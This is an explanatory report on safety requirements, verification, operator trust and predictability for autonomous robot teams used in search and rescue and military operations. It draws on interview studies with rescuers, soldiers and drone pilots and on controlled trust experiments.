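# Safety assurance requirements for autonomous robot teams in search and rescue and military operations

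## Robot teams, their operators and what safety assurance means

A robot team is two or more robots that share information or tasks to carry out one mission. Rescue services and armed forces test such teams, and in some places already use them, for dangerous work such as searching a collapsed building or scouting a street under fire. One or a few operators supervise the whole team. Safety assurance means giving those operators, and everyone the robots could harm, good reason to think the team is safe enough for the job.

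After an earthquake, an operator at a command post outside an apartment block might send in three ground robots and two drones to look for survivors. Twelve minutes later, the radio link to one ground robot and one drone fails, and the screen shows only their last known positions. Both may be searching behind a thick concrete wall and about to come back in range, or the ground robot may be lying on its side in a stairwell. The operator has to tell a rescue crew waiting at the door whether the robots have searched the second floor, and decide whether to send a third robot after the missing two and risk losing it in the same place.

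The operator can answer only if someone has decided beforehand what a robot does when it loses contact, checked that it does that, and told the operator.

### Forms of supervision

What the operator can do about the silent robots depends on how the operator was controlling the team. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes a team that Australia's research agency CSIRO and its partners entered in a US underground search competition, which ended in 2021. Its operator had four options. In remote driving (teleoperation), the operator steers one robot directly. With waypoints, the operator marks points on a map and the robot finds its own way between them. In directed autonomy, the robots divide the work among themselves, and the operator influences the division by assigning a task or marking part of the map as a priority.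 In full autonomy, the robots run the mission without operator input.

Under directed autonomy, the operator is still in charge but no longer decides most of what happens. The CSIRO robots bid for tasks, and the best-placed robot with the right equipment took the job. Any robot could finish exploring a corridor that another had left half done. A robot headed back towards the base when it had data to deliver or its battery ran low, and it could carry a teammate's data as well as its own. The operator could also order a robot to drop a small radio relay, which extended the network deeper underground. With a system like this in the apartment block, the silent drone may be on its way out with its neighbour's map.

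Remotely driven robots are still in use. Snake robots of this kind searched rubble after the Venezuelan earthquake of 24 June 2026, according to Gouin-Peyrot's *Au Venezuela : des robots serpents fouillent les décombres* (2026). Military development is moving away from remote driving. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the US Department of War is working on software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. The department's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) wants operators to command these fleets in plain language, by stating effects, constraints, timing and priorities. Such orders are easy to give but hard to make precise. For example, "Search the east wing first and stay away from the gas main" doesn't specify how far away the robots must stay, or whether they should still search the east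 wing first if one of them detects knocking in the west wing.

A swarm is a large robot team whose overall behaviour comes mostly from many local interactions. People command groups of the robots rather than single machines. Experts disagree on the minimum size, with some accepting two robots and others wanting at least forty, according to *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. How the robots coordinate matters more than how many there are. The 1,218 drones in a light show for the 2018 Winter Olympics were not a swarm in this sense because an external computer commanded each one.

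In 2020 Ekelhof and Persi Paoli judged that robotic swarms were not yet operational. Armies have since held larger demonstrations, including a live-fire exercise with coordinated drone strikes (Singsit, 2026, *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has also tested a small team of four ground vehicles, which detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats (Tom's Hardware, *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*).

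### From a requirement to a safety case

A requirement states what the team must or must not do, precisely enough that someone can check it. "The team must be safe" is too vague to check. A more precise requirement is "A robot that has had no radio contact for five minutes must return to the last place where it had contact", which an engineer can check by blocking the signal and timing the robot's response.

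Verification is checking that a system meets its stated requirements. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) describes the main methods: a mathematical proof about the system, a proof about a simplified model of it, or a large number of tests, often in simulation. It also explains why engineers have to break big safety goals into smaller ones. If the goal is less than one accident per million hours of operation, a single robot would have to run continuously for 114 years to reach a million hours, and even a large fleet would spend a long time in service, unverified, before it had accumulated enough hours. Engineers therefore derive requirements for the sensors, motors and control software that together should achieve the goal, and check those. Somebody then has to show that meeting the smaller requirements does achieve the overall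 goal.

Some checking can happen during the mission, using a runtime monitor, which is software that checks a system as it runs and warns or acts when the system breaks a requirement. On the silent ground robot, a monitor could detect that five minutes have passed and the robot has not turned back. Leahy and colleagues point out that detecting a problem is easier than deciding how to respond. Engineers must still work out what the robot should do if, for example, the way back has collapsed.

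The return rule could pass all of these checks and still be the wrong rule. A rescue crew may well want a robot that has found a living person to stay there with its lamp on, even if it loses contact. Verification cannot catch this error, because the robot is doing exactly what the requirement specifies. Catching it requires validation, which checks that the requirements and the system meet the users' real needs.

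A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the apartment block, the top claim might be that no crew enters a room because of out-of-date robot data. The support for that claim would be the return rule and its test records, a display that shows the age of every report, and proof that operators know how to read it. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 Manchester workshop on inspection robots, where six UK regulatory and assurance bodies discussed what they expect from safety cases. One expectation was evidence that human operators can intervene when needed. This is reasonable, but operators cannot intervene while a robot is behind a concrete wall with no radio, so a safety case for a robot team needs a separate argument for those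 periods.

### Trust, trustworthiness and two kinds of predictability

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a robot team when its failure would matter, and trustworthiness is how far the team deserves that reliance. In *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) want both, meaning a system that is safe and that people can see is safe.

An operator's trust in a robot team can easily differ from the team's reliability. An operator who has run five smooth missions may tell the crew that the second floor is clear because the robots have always finished a floor by now. A colleague who once lost a robot down a lift shaft may drive every machine by hand and search only a quarter of the building. Neither has calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the team is in the situation at hand. A team that works well in a dry car park, for example,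 may be useless in smoke. A questionnaire can measure an operator's trust but cannot show that the team has earned it, while a proof about the software can provide evidence of the team's reliability but cannot show how much the operator trusts it.

Predictability causes more confusion, because operators and engineers use the word for different things. For an operator, it is how well one can say in advance what the team will do. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) write that a robot's actions should be predictable enough for others to rely on them when planning their own. They also describe two other needs, observability and directability. Observability means that teammates can see a robot's relevant status and what it knows about the task and its surroundings. Directability means that teammates can steer one another's behaviour. Transparency, which is closely related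 to observability, is how far the team shows its state, plans and reasons to the operator.

Engineers often mean repeatable behaviour instead. A deterministic system gives the same output every time it gets the same input, but this may not satisfy the operator. For example, two ground robots, A and B, have two rooms to search. Their only rule is to split the rooms so that the total driving distance is as short as possible.

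| | Distance to room 1 | Distance to room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 10 m | 12 m |
| Robot B | 14 m | 20 m |

If robot A takes room 1 and robot B takes room 2, they drive 10 + 20 = 30 metres in total. If they swap rooms, they drive 12 + 14 = 26 metres, so A sets off for room 2. The operator sees A turn away from the nearest door and B cross the floor to reach it. This surprises the operator, although an engineer would call the team perfectly predictable because it makes the same choice every time.

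Now suppose that, before the robots set off, a drone finds rubble blocking a corridor, which lengthens A's route to room 2 from 12 metres to 18. The second plan now totals 18 + 14 = 32 metres, so the first plan is shorter and A goes to room 1. An operator who had learned from experience to expect A to go to room 2 is wrong again, this time because of a change in a corridor that nobody at the command post was watching.

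An operator who knew the rule and had the distances on screen could have got both cases right. So predictability in the operator's sense depends on the team, the person and the place together. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, likewise say that a weapon's predictability varies with the user's understanding and the surroundings. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, had already said that military AI should both do what people expect and do it for reasons they can follow.

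### Why a team is harder to assure than one robot

The same two robots can fail even if neither has a fault. Suppose the drone's report about the blocked corridor reaches A but not B. A's software compares 30 metres with 32 and sends A to room 1. B's software still compares 30 metres with 26 and sends B to room 1 as well. Neither robot searches room 2, because each one's plan assigns that room to the other. Testing A and B separately would find nothing wrong.

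This is a small example of emergent behaviour, which is team behaviour that is not programmed into any single robot. People disagree about how serious the problem is. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that some participants in UN talks in 2016 considered autonomous swarms inherently unpredictable, while some researchers think simple group behaviours can be forecast even if the details cannot. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for predicting the group's behaviour from the individual robots' rules. Assurance can proceed without settling this disagreement because, on either view, evidence about single robots does not show how the team will behave, and somebody has to model or test the team as a whole.

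Shared faults undermine the usual case for using several robots. Suppose each of three robots has a one in ten chance of missing a survivor. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same person one time in a thousand. But robots in a team often run the same software. If their image recognition cannot identify a person covered in grey dust, all three will drive past that person, and the one in a thousand figure no longer applies. Adding backup systems is an imperfect fix. Spazian and colleagues warn that redundancy can make a system more complex and weaken human oversight.

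Task reallocation greatly increases the number of possible cases. Eight tasks can be assigned to five robots in 5⁸ = 390,625 ways, before counting the order of the tasks or the state of the batteries, so no test programme will try them all. Reallocation also makes it harder for the operator to know what each robot is doing, since a robot assigned to the stairwell can be given another task while the operator is looking elsewhere.

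The operator is usually attending to something else. The CSIRO team set its object detectors to accept many false alarms to avoid missing objects, and the operator had to review every detection before submitting it. Robinson and colleagues explain that candidate reports from several robots would have overwhelmed the operator, so the team added software on the robots to filter the reports. Filters like this save the operator's attention, but the operator then depends on them, so they need their own requirements.

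### What rescue and military missions share, and where they differ

Much of this applies equally to a fire brigade and an infantry company. Both work under time pressure, on ground that has changed since it was last mapped, with radios that cut out. The two settings can also overlap. UNITED24 Media's *5 Robots That Help Save Your Life After a Russian Strike* describes how Ukrainian rescuers use robots to fight fires and clear rubble after Russian missile and drone attacks. A requirement for handling lost contact that works in one setting is a sensible first draft for the other.

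It may be only a first draft, because a military team has an adversary who can jam the link, fake a position signal or take over a robot. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a swarm that can spread out around a radio beacon, search, and then find its way back to the beacon. This is useful after an earthquake, but in a battle the enemy can attack the beacon. The return rule from the apartment block has a similar weakness, since an enemy who knows it can jam the robots and wait for them at the last point of contact.

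If a search robot mistakes a coat for a body, its operator spends half a minute checking a photograph, but an armed robot's mistake can kill. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes a period after deployment in which an autonomous weapon can apply force without direct human approval. Older air-defence guns also fire on sensor input, but they stay in one place, which limits what they can encounter. An operator has more difficulty predicting where and when a mobile weapon will attack. The UN expert group on these weapons has agreed that accountability cannot pass to machines. Spazian and colleagues add that human responsibility continues after use, when somebody must work out why the system behaved as it did and whether those in charge could reasonably have foreseen it. Military requirements therefore have to cover what the robots record as well as how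 they behave.

Rescue and military operations also differ in who accepts the risk. The Los Angeles fire department values its robots most for keeping crews out of places they might not survive, according to Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026). An incident commander can weigh a robot's chance of bringing down loose rubble against the alternative, which may be sending a firefighter or nobody. The trapped person has no say in the decision, but the operation is for their benefit. A military commander accepts risk on behalf of soldiers under orders. Civilians near the target have not agreed to any risk and gain nothing from the mission, so "safe enough" cannot mean the same thing for them as it does for the unit that launched the robots.

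### Requirements that come late

Ideally, engineers would write all the safety requirements before building anything. The organisers of the Manchester workshop say they want assurance to stop being an afterthought, which implies that it usually is one. A retrospective requirement is one written after a mission, an accident or a finished design has shown the need for it.

The apartment block mission could lead to a new safety requirement even if nobody gets hurt. At the debriefing, the operator might say that the worst part was not knowing which rooms the robots had reached before they stopped reporting. The team would then require the display to show when a robot last reported from each room. After an accident, there is more pressure to add a requirement, and attention narrows to what went wrong. If the third robot had followed the two missing robots into the stairwell and knocked debris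 onto a rescuer, investigators would probably demand that no robot enter an area where another has stopped reporting unless the operator agrees. That rule would address this accident, but it is much less clear whether it would help with the next one.

The remaining occasion is when someone tries to approve an existing system, prove something about it or fit it into established procedures. This happened with Perdix, a swarm of 103 small drones that the US military released from combat aircraft in a 2016 test. Planners asked for a flight plan for each drone, as they would for any aircraft, but there were none because the drones worked out their paths in the air. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli recount that the planners had to ask instead for "a box", a limit on where the swarm could fly that left the routes inside it to the drones.

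## What rescuers and soldiers say they need

The Perdix planners learned what they needed from the swarm only after the drones were built. Researchers can learn some of this earlier by asking the people who would operate a robot team or work beside one. Since 2020 they have interviewed police officers, firefighters, soldiers and drone pilots. Most groups want robots that need little attention, and most also want a person to make the important decisions, but it is hard to have both.

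### Police searches for missing people

Zhou, Twardy and colleagues (2026), in *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search*, held focus groups with eight police officers from five agencies in Virginia. The officers ranged from detectives to a major, and all had worked on searches for missing people. Each session lasted about 90 minutes and began with slides about ground robots cheap enough for a small department. The researchers then asked the officers to work through cases, such as using three robots to look for someone in a residential area. They could not record the sessions because of police confidentiality, so the findings are based on their notes.

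Much of the discussion was about how officers search now. They first consider what kind of person is missing. Children tend to stay near home and head for water, while people with dementia may hide in a backyard or keep walking along a pavement. The commander divides the map into zones, sends out teams, and revises the plan whenever a team reports a sighting or finding nothing. Commanders use a mix of mapping tools and a reference book on how lost people behave, and they usually have too few officers.

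Zhou and colleagues turned these accounts into six design requirements, which include four demands that are directly relevant to assurance. One is light supervision, which is needed because of the staff shortage. A lieutenant said that "even small reductions in workload matter", and a robot that needs a driver takes an officer away from the search. A commander should therefore be able to give a robot a zone or a path and let it work on its own, and the robot should report its status and when it has finished.

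Commanders also need plans they can edit. The officers said that people often don't behave as expected for their age or condition, so they adjust the standard search plan in every case. Software that produced a single "best" plan would be of little use. Commanders should be able to redraw a route on the map or type a short order to search a stretch of pavement again.

Zhou and colleagues also want the software to explain each change it suggests by showing what changed, what triggered the change and what is still uncertain. Suppose a robot is searching a park for a man with dementia when a neighbour reports a man in a green coat near the canal, and the software suggests moving the robot to the towpath. The commander should see the new route, the neighbour's report and a note that the coat is the only match. The officers said that witnesses often confuse green with blue, so a commander who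 saw this note might well leave the robot in the park.

The remaining demand is for an audit trail that records every reassignment, the evidence behind it, and who approved it and when. Police may have to explain long afterwards why they searched one area before another.

The case for light supervision comes fairly directly from what the officers said, while the case for stated reasons and an audit trail is more the researchers' inference from how officers plan searches and answer for them. That inference is sensible, but the researchers did not test whether a commander would read the reasons during a search.

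These demands can also conflict. If five robots each change their plan every five minutes and the commander has to approve every change, the commander must make 60 decisions an hour, which is too many for light supervision.

### Firefighters and drone swarms

Firefighters had described a similar conflict several years earlier. For *Mutual Shaping in Swarm Robotics* (2020), Carrillo-Zapata, Milner and colleagues spoke to 37 people in three sectors, including 23 who worked for fire and rescue services in the UK and Spain. The researchers showed the fire and rescue participants four imagined uses of a swarm, from mapping a burning building to putting out a forest fire, and gave them the same questionnaire before and after the session.

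Afterwards, 22 of the 23 firefighters said they would be very or extremely likely to accept a robot's help. They mainly wanted help with gathering information. More than half chose tasks such as locating victims and mapping the building, and far fewer chose putting out the fire or carrying people out. They said they already deal with a fire quickly once they know where it is, but the first report is often wrong about the address, the type of fire or whether anyone is inside.

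Fifteen participants preferred semi-autonomous robots, which do some tasks by themselves but still take human input. Participants worried about actions with knock-on effects, such as a robot opening a window, which might feed the fire with fresh air. One participant said that their service would not accept the corporate risk of autonomous firefighting, because a single failure that killed someone would outweigh a long run of successes.

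The firefighters also set conditions for trusting a swarm. It should be quick to deploy and maintain, stay out of the way of crews and casualties, and give them short, relevant information instead of raw data. It should store its data with timestamps for internal investigations. Above all, it should be reliable, and one participant warned that the first failure would lose the crews' support. Engineers cannot yet test whether a swarm is reliable enough to meet this standard. For example, a swarm that fails on one deployment in a hundred, at a station that uses it twice a week, will fail about once a year, and the firefighters did not say whether they would accept that.

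Their preferences also shifted easily. Before the session, three of them thought "many" robots would be the most useful number, and afterwards ten did. They may have learned what swarms are good for, but they may also have been influenced by the people who build swarms, with whom they had spent the session. Two of the three groups met in the researchers' own robotics laboratory.

For *Drone Swarms in Forest Firefighting*, Bjurling, Granlund and colleagues (2020) held workshops with eight members of two Swedish fire departments that already flew single drones. The participants laid out a forest fire on a paper map, using coloured plastic cubes for drones, fire engines and crews. They showed how they would fight the fire first with the drone they had, then with an imaginary swarm.

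In the swarm version, the operator kept switching between four levels of control: the whole swarm, a group within it, a single drone, and the camera or cargo on that drone. An operator might send one drone to drop water on a hot spot while another group lit the way for crews on the ground. While steering that drone, the operator would still need to know what the others were doing. A stop button for the whole swarm would not be enough. The participants also imagined the swarm using the crews' GPS positions so that it never dropped water on them, which is close to a safety requirement.

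These Swedish firefighters were happy for drones to fight the fire, and so were the 15 firefighters from around the world in *Use case design for swarms of firefighting UAVs via mutual shaping* (2024). The use that stood out in 18.5 hours of interviews was a swarm that patrols high-risk areas for long periods and attacks a wildfire in its first minutes. This seems to contradict the British and Spanish answers. The setting may explain part of the difference, since a badly aimed load of water on an empty hillside does less harm than an opened window in an occupied building. The framing may also explain part of it, because the 2024 study was designed to find out how firefighters would use drones that carry heavy loads. An attack within minutes leaves little time for someone to approve each drop.

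### Who should talk to the robots

In *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones*, Li, Katsiuba and colleagues (2024) interviewed people at two field trials of a drone system that communicated with crews through lights, sound and a screen. The firefighters found the visual signals adequate, but the audio gave them too much information. Li and colleagues also expect that drones could shift people's work towards supervising and making decisions, which would change what firefighters have to learn.

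*Firefighting with Drone Assistance* (Boonyard, Jouffrais and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 firefighting professionals in Thailand about their experience with drones and what they wanted from them. Many preferred to get updates from a dedicated drone pilot rather than from the drone itself. *Navigating Partial Automation in Firefighting with Drones* (2025), a follow-up paper by the same researchers, gives some of the reasons. One coordinator explained that automatic alerts can be ambiguous, so the team checks with the pilot before acting. The researchers add that automated systems may detect a problem, such as a sudden rise in temperature, without making clear that a person should take over.

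The Thai firefighters wanted someone they could question to stand between them and the machine, but they were not asking to do without automation. The rescue crew at the door of the apartment block would probably also prefer to have a colleague tell them that nobody has searched the second floor than to get alerts from five robots.

A pilot flying a single drone can give full attention to answering the crew's questions, but the operator of a robot team must also supervise every robot. A preference that lightens the crew's workload therefore adds to the operator's, so a workload requirement must specify whose workload it covers.

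### Soldiers working beside robots

Soldiers explicitly described a conflict between control and workload. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) reports a study with eight soldiers at a virtual-reality laboratory in the Netherlands. In the scenario, an explosion has hit a block of flats in a town threatened by a separatist group. One team has to rescue victims, and another has to gather intelligence covertly and prevent a second attack. Each team has three soldiers and five unarmed, dog-shaped robots with the abilities that the researchers expected such robots to have in about eight years. The soldiers walked through the scene on a treadmill and came back a week later for a workshop.

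The study was about meaningful human control, which the researchers define as people making all the moral decisions and machines making none. Several soldiers said this control was important but should not add to their work, for example by requiring them to approve many of the robots' activities. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. In response, the researchers added two requirements to the next version of the design, one to limit the amount of communication and one to keep soldiers aware of where each robot is and what it is doing. Both are retrospective requirements, although a simulation was enough to reveal them.

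Many of the soldiers' other demands would be familiar to a firefighter. They wanted accurate image recognition, robots that could explain themselves, training together with the robots, and clear responsibility within the chain of command. Other demands came from having an enemy. The soldiers had trouble telling whether a robot in front of them was friendly, and they pointed out that a robot can reveal that troops are coming. They also said that covert missions need robots that move silently, which no firefighter in these studies asked for.

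Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest making more decisions in advance to keep control without constant approvals. Before a surveillance flight, for instance, a commander could forbid the drone to fly low over civilians, so nobody would have to decide this during the flight. But the commander knows less about the situation beforehand than during the mission. The soldiers said that missions seldom go entirely to plan, so the robots would also need instructions for likely deviations.

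Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that close control assumes machines with little autonomy and leads to micromanagement. They say commanders should instead treat robots more like subordinates, by stating the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and leaving the method open. They base this argument on military doctrine, not interviews. Among people, this style of command depends on mutual trust and a shared understanding of the problem, and the researchers reach mixed conclusions about how far machines can meet such principles.

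Some military experts would resist the idea. In a survey reported in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), one respondent preferred a person "in the loop", who approves an action before the machine takes it, to a person "on the loop", who watches and can step in. Another wanted human involvement in every decision about weapons, navigation or anything that could injure or kill. Robot teams make navigation decisions all the time, so this demand, taken literally, would bring back the stream of approvals that the Dutch soldiers did not want. The two groups may disagree less than it appears, since the soldiers were working with unarmed robots and the survey respondents were thinking partly about weapons.

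Larger surveys cover attitudes more than design. Brookings' *Trust but verify* describes evidence that US troops' willingness to work with AI depends on technical, operational and oversight conditions. iHLS's *Enhancing Trust in Manned-Unmanned Teams* reports on a survey of 800 Australian officer cadets and midshipmen, and concludes that frontline personnel are more apprehensive than their commanders about working with uncrewed systems. The sample is far larger than any in the interview studies, but the respondents were still training to be officers.

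### Pilots who have had to intervene

For *Avoiding automation surprise*, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine pilots of medium and large drones, five of them serving in the Royal Air Force. Each pilot recalled one occasion when they had intervened during automated flight and another when the aircraft had prompted them to. The pilots talked most about what the displays showed, but they also often mentioned the aircraft's condition, the reliability of its technology and the work of monitoring it all.

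In three of the nine cases where the pilot acted first, the reason was a fault that the aircraft had not yet reported. A display that showed only the system's own warnings would probably have hidden those faults, which complicates the firefighters' request for short, digested information. One answer might be to give the crew a summary and let the operator look at the details behind it. But looking takes time, and one operator in charge of several robots may have less of it than these pilots, who worked in crews of several people per aircraft.

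Parnell, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy UAV Relationships*, asked six drone operators, one with a military background, to imagine moving from one drone to a swarm. None had flown a swarm. They asked for predictability more clearly than participants in any of the other studies. One operator wanted to know what a failing drone would do and how the others would respond. Another imagined half of the drones suddenly landing, which could be a sensible precaution if a crewed aircraft was approaching one side of the search area, but would alarm an operator who did not know the rule. A third asked how much attention one faulty drone would take while the operator was still managing the other nine.

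As in the example of two robots dividing up two rooms, these operators need to know the team's rules and see on the display which rule currently applies. An engineer is more likely to be able to provide that than to predict a swarm's behaviour in general.

### The demands side by side

The table sorts the main demands from all these studies. Some of the entries are researchers' interpretations of what people told them.

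| Demand | Police and firefighters | Soldiers and drone pilots | Stated as a number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Works on every deployment and gives accurate information | Accurate image recognition, dependable technology | No |
| Predictability | No actions with unexpected knock-on effects | Known behaviour for the whole team when one robot fails | No |
| Transparency | Short, relevant information and a reason for each change of plan | Location and activity of robots that are out of sight | No |
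| Ability to intervene | Editable plans, control of a group or a single drone | New orders during the mission, human decisions on weapons | Only as a rating |
| Workload | Little supervision, no flood of audio messages | No constant requests for approval | No |
| Accountability | Timestamped data and a record of who approved what | Clear responsibility in the chain of command | No |

In *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, experts gave an average score of 4.50 to the statement that autonomous teammates must accept new guidance when conditions or priorities change. The score measures how strongly they agreed and does not specify how quickly a robot must obey or how often it may fail to.

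Nobody in these studies gave a maximum number of approvals per hour or a maximum age for a robot's last known position. The useful numbers come from people's descriptions of their current work. The Swedish drone operators often land their drone to save its battery and send it up every 10 to 15 minutes for a new view of the fire. This suggests how old a picture they can tolerate in a forest, though a crew inside a burning building would surely need a newer one. The Dutch soldiers noticed that a robot dog sees from a height of 70 centimetres and could miss what a standing person sees from 180. An engineer could turn either remark into a requirement, and systematic methods exist for doing this.

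### Stated preferences and actual behaviour

Even a precise demand from these interviews would reflect the views of only a few people. The largest interview study of rescuers had 23 participants, and several others had eight or fewer. Researchers often recruited participants through existing contacts or from departments that already used drones. Such studies are useful for finding needs that engineers had not thought of, but they cannot show how common those needs are. A need that nobody mentioned may also be important.

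Most participants had also never used a robot team. The main exceptions were the operators of the CSIRO team, whom researchers interviewed after its missions. Bjurling and colleagues discuss the difficulty of stating requirements for an unfamiliar technology as the "envisioned world problem". A new technology can change people's work so much that their original requirements no longer fit. People also tend to have vague ideas about a future system, and can be too confident that they have foreseen all its effects. A firefighter who wants to approve every robot's route may be picturing two robots, and may not want to approve routes for ten.

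People can also use a real system differently from how its designers planned. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* describes live-fire gunnery exercises in which US Army crews operated weaponised robotic vehicles. The crews often reached qualifying scores but reported only low to moderate trust. They chose to do many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the automation, even after substantial training. Their caution may have been justified because the technology was at an early stage, but interviewing them about how much automation they wanted would not have settled this.

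People's preferences can make them perform worse. Mott and Williams (2023), in *How Can Dog Handlers Help Us Understand the Future of Wilderness Search*, interviewed three volunteers who search for lost hikers with dogs. A dog is not a robot, but these handlers have worked for years with a partner that can sense things they cannot and that they only partly control. All three said that handlers, especially new ones, tend to second-guess a skilled dog. On one handler's first mission, his dog tried to lead him out of the assigned search area towards the next peak, where the missing men were. The coordinators wanted the team to stay in its area, and he did not argue. The men later got home by themselves.

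Search dog handlers learn how far to trust their dogs through exercises in which neither the handler nor the tester knows where the "lost" person is, so the handler has to rely on the dog. They also learn when the dog is likely to do badly, for example on a hot, dry day when the scent rises out of reach. If asked before this training what he needed, a new handler might well request more control over the dog.

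## Controlled experiments on trust and predictability

In controlled experiments on people's trust in robots, researchers decide when a robot fails and who sees it fail. They therefore know how reliable the robot was and can compare that with how much people relied on it.

### Measuring trust and predictability

Researchers most often measure trust with a questionnaire. A standard one has 14 items, and researchers often give it before and after a session. It records what people say they feel, and repeating it every minute would disrupt the work.

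Researchers can also measure trust by watching what people do. Reliance means using the robot when there is another option. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, measured trust by whether people finding their way through a virtual maze chose to use a robot guide. In a takeover, the reverse of reliance, the operator overrides the team or drives a robot by hand. Takeovers are harder to interpret because the operator may have good reason to distrust the robot, like the drone pilots who intervened because of a fault that the aircraft had not reported.

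To measure predictability, researchers freeze the screen without warning, ask the operator what will happen next, and compare the answer with what happens. The same technique can test whether the operator has noticed what is on the screen and understood what it means.

In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) had 51 participants supervise a simulated ring of robots searching a square 50 km across for 30 survivors. Widening the ring sped up the search but made detections less certain. The study combined a questionnaire before each session, participants' reports during the session whenever their trust rose or fell, and their use of a slider to change the ring's width. Narrowing the ring around a suspected survivor is part of the operator's job, even though moving the slider could look like a takeover.

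### When the measures disagree

Milivojevic, Sobhani and colleagues (2024) found in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* that participants' trust ratings did not match their behaviour. They recruited 22 people, including a police officer and a firefighter, at a former department store in Bristol. Each participant played a firefighter checking a building for gas leaks with two small wheeled robots, and used a tablet to scan ten codes. Five codes represented safe valves, which the participant could check alone. The other five represented damaged pipes, which a robot had to come over and film for ten seconds.

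For half the participants, the robots stopped responding from the third minute to the sixth. The tablet warned of a possible communications problem, and anyone who called a robot got the message "Robot is unavailable".

One group of participants rated their trust significantly lower afterwards than the other group did. They sent the robots about 35 messages on average, against 12 in the other group, and took 8 minutes 28 seconds, compared with 6 minutes 15 seconds. They also completed fewer joint tasks on average (4.4 against 4.9), but this difference was not significant.

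The joint tasks provide little evidence about trust here, because participants could not check a damaged pipe without a robot and had to go back to the robots however they felt about them. How often people rely on a robot is a measure of trust only when they have a real alternative.

Participants had all seen the same messages but also disagreed about what had happened. Some suspected a signal fault, some thought the robots were doing something more important, and some found them selfish or rude. Hidden experimenters were driving both robots throughout. One participant said they would return only to "half trust", because the robots could cut out for a long time. That may be better calibrated than a full recovery of trust would have been. Some participants also thought one robot was much slower than the other, although the two had identical hardware and moved at about the same speed.

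### Following a faulty robot

Overtrust means relying on a robot more than is warranted. The best-known example comes from Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*. *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016) describes the procedure. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led volunteers, most of them students, to a conference room. For some of them, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. After the conference room door closed, the hallway filled with artificial smoke and an alarm went off. Volunteers who opened the door saw the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through.

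In the main test, all 26 people in the final count followed the robot, although half had just seen it perform poorly. Ubergizmo (2016) reports that 30 people took part, of whom two stayed in the room and two were left out for unrelated reasons. Including the two who stayed, 26 of 28 people (93%) followed the robot. R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) reports that of all 42 volunteers, some of whom saw the robot fail more obviously, 37 followed it, two waited with it and three used the marked exit. People questioned the robot only when it made mistakes during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

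The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several explanations the researchers considered for why the volunteers followed the robot. The volunteers may have sensed they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. Young students may also trust technology more than other people do. If any of these explanations is right, the result is weaker evidence of how people would behave in a real fire.

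A later experiment found the same readiness to follow. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning in a study with 112 participants, and about 95% followed a robot towards a distant, less familiar exit. This alone isn't evidence of overtrust, because a distant exit still leads out of the building.

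The setting seems to strongly affect whether people trust a robot. GTRI notes that in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. People in a smoky corridor did follow such a robot. The many trust experiments done on a screen may therefore not show how people would behave in an emergency. Live tests are hard to run, and *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes an attempt at a compromise between the two methods. Researchers would still have to check that people behave the same way in a headset as in a live test.

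An evacuee is usually seeing the robot for the first time and has seconds to decide whether to trust it. An operator can draw on training and a record of past missions, but that record can also lead to overtrust.

### A good record in the wrong terrain

A simple model shows how this can happen to an operator who reasons sensibly. Suppose a robot team has some fixed but unknown chance of completing a search. Before the first mission, the operator considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, which statisticians call a Beta(1,1) distribution. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the operator's belief becomes Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *f*), and the expected reliability is

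(1 + *s*) / (2 + *s* + *f*).

With 18 successes and 2 failures, this gives 19/22, or about 0.86. It is below the raw success rate of 0.90 because the starting belief counts as one extra success and one extra failure.

Now suppose that all 20 searches were in dry car parks, and the next is in a smoke-filled basement, where the team's true reliability is 0.6. The operator's estimate of 0.86 is too high by 0.26. If the fire service sends a crew to recheck a floor whenever the team's reliability is below 0.75, the operator will skip a necessary recheck. The operator could not detect the error from the record of earlier searches, because the model gives only about a 0.2% chance that the reliability is 0.6 or lower.

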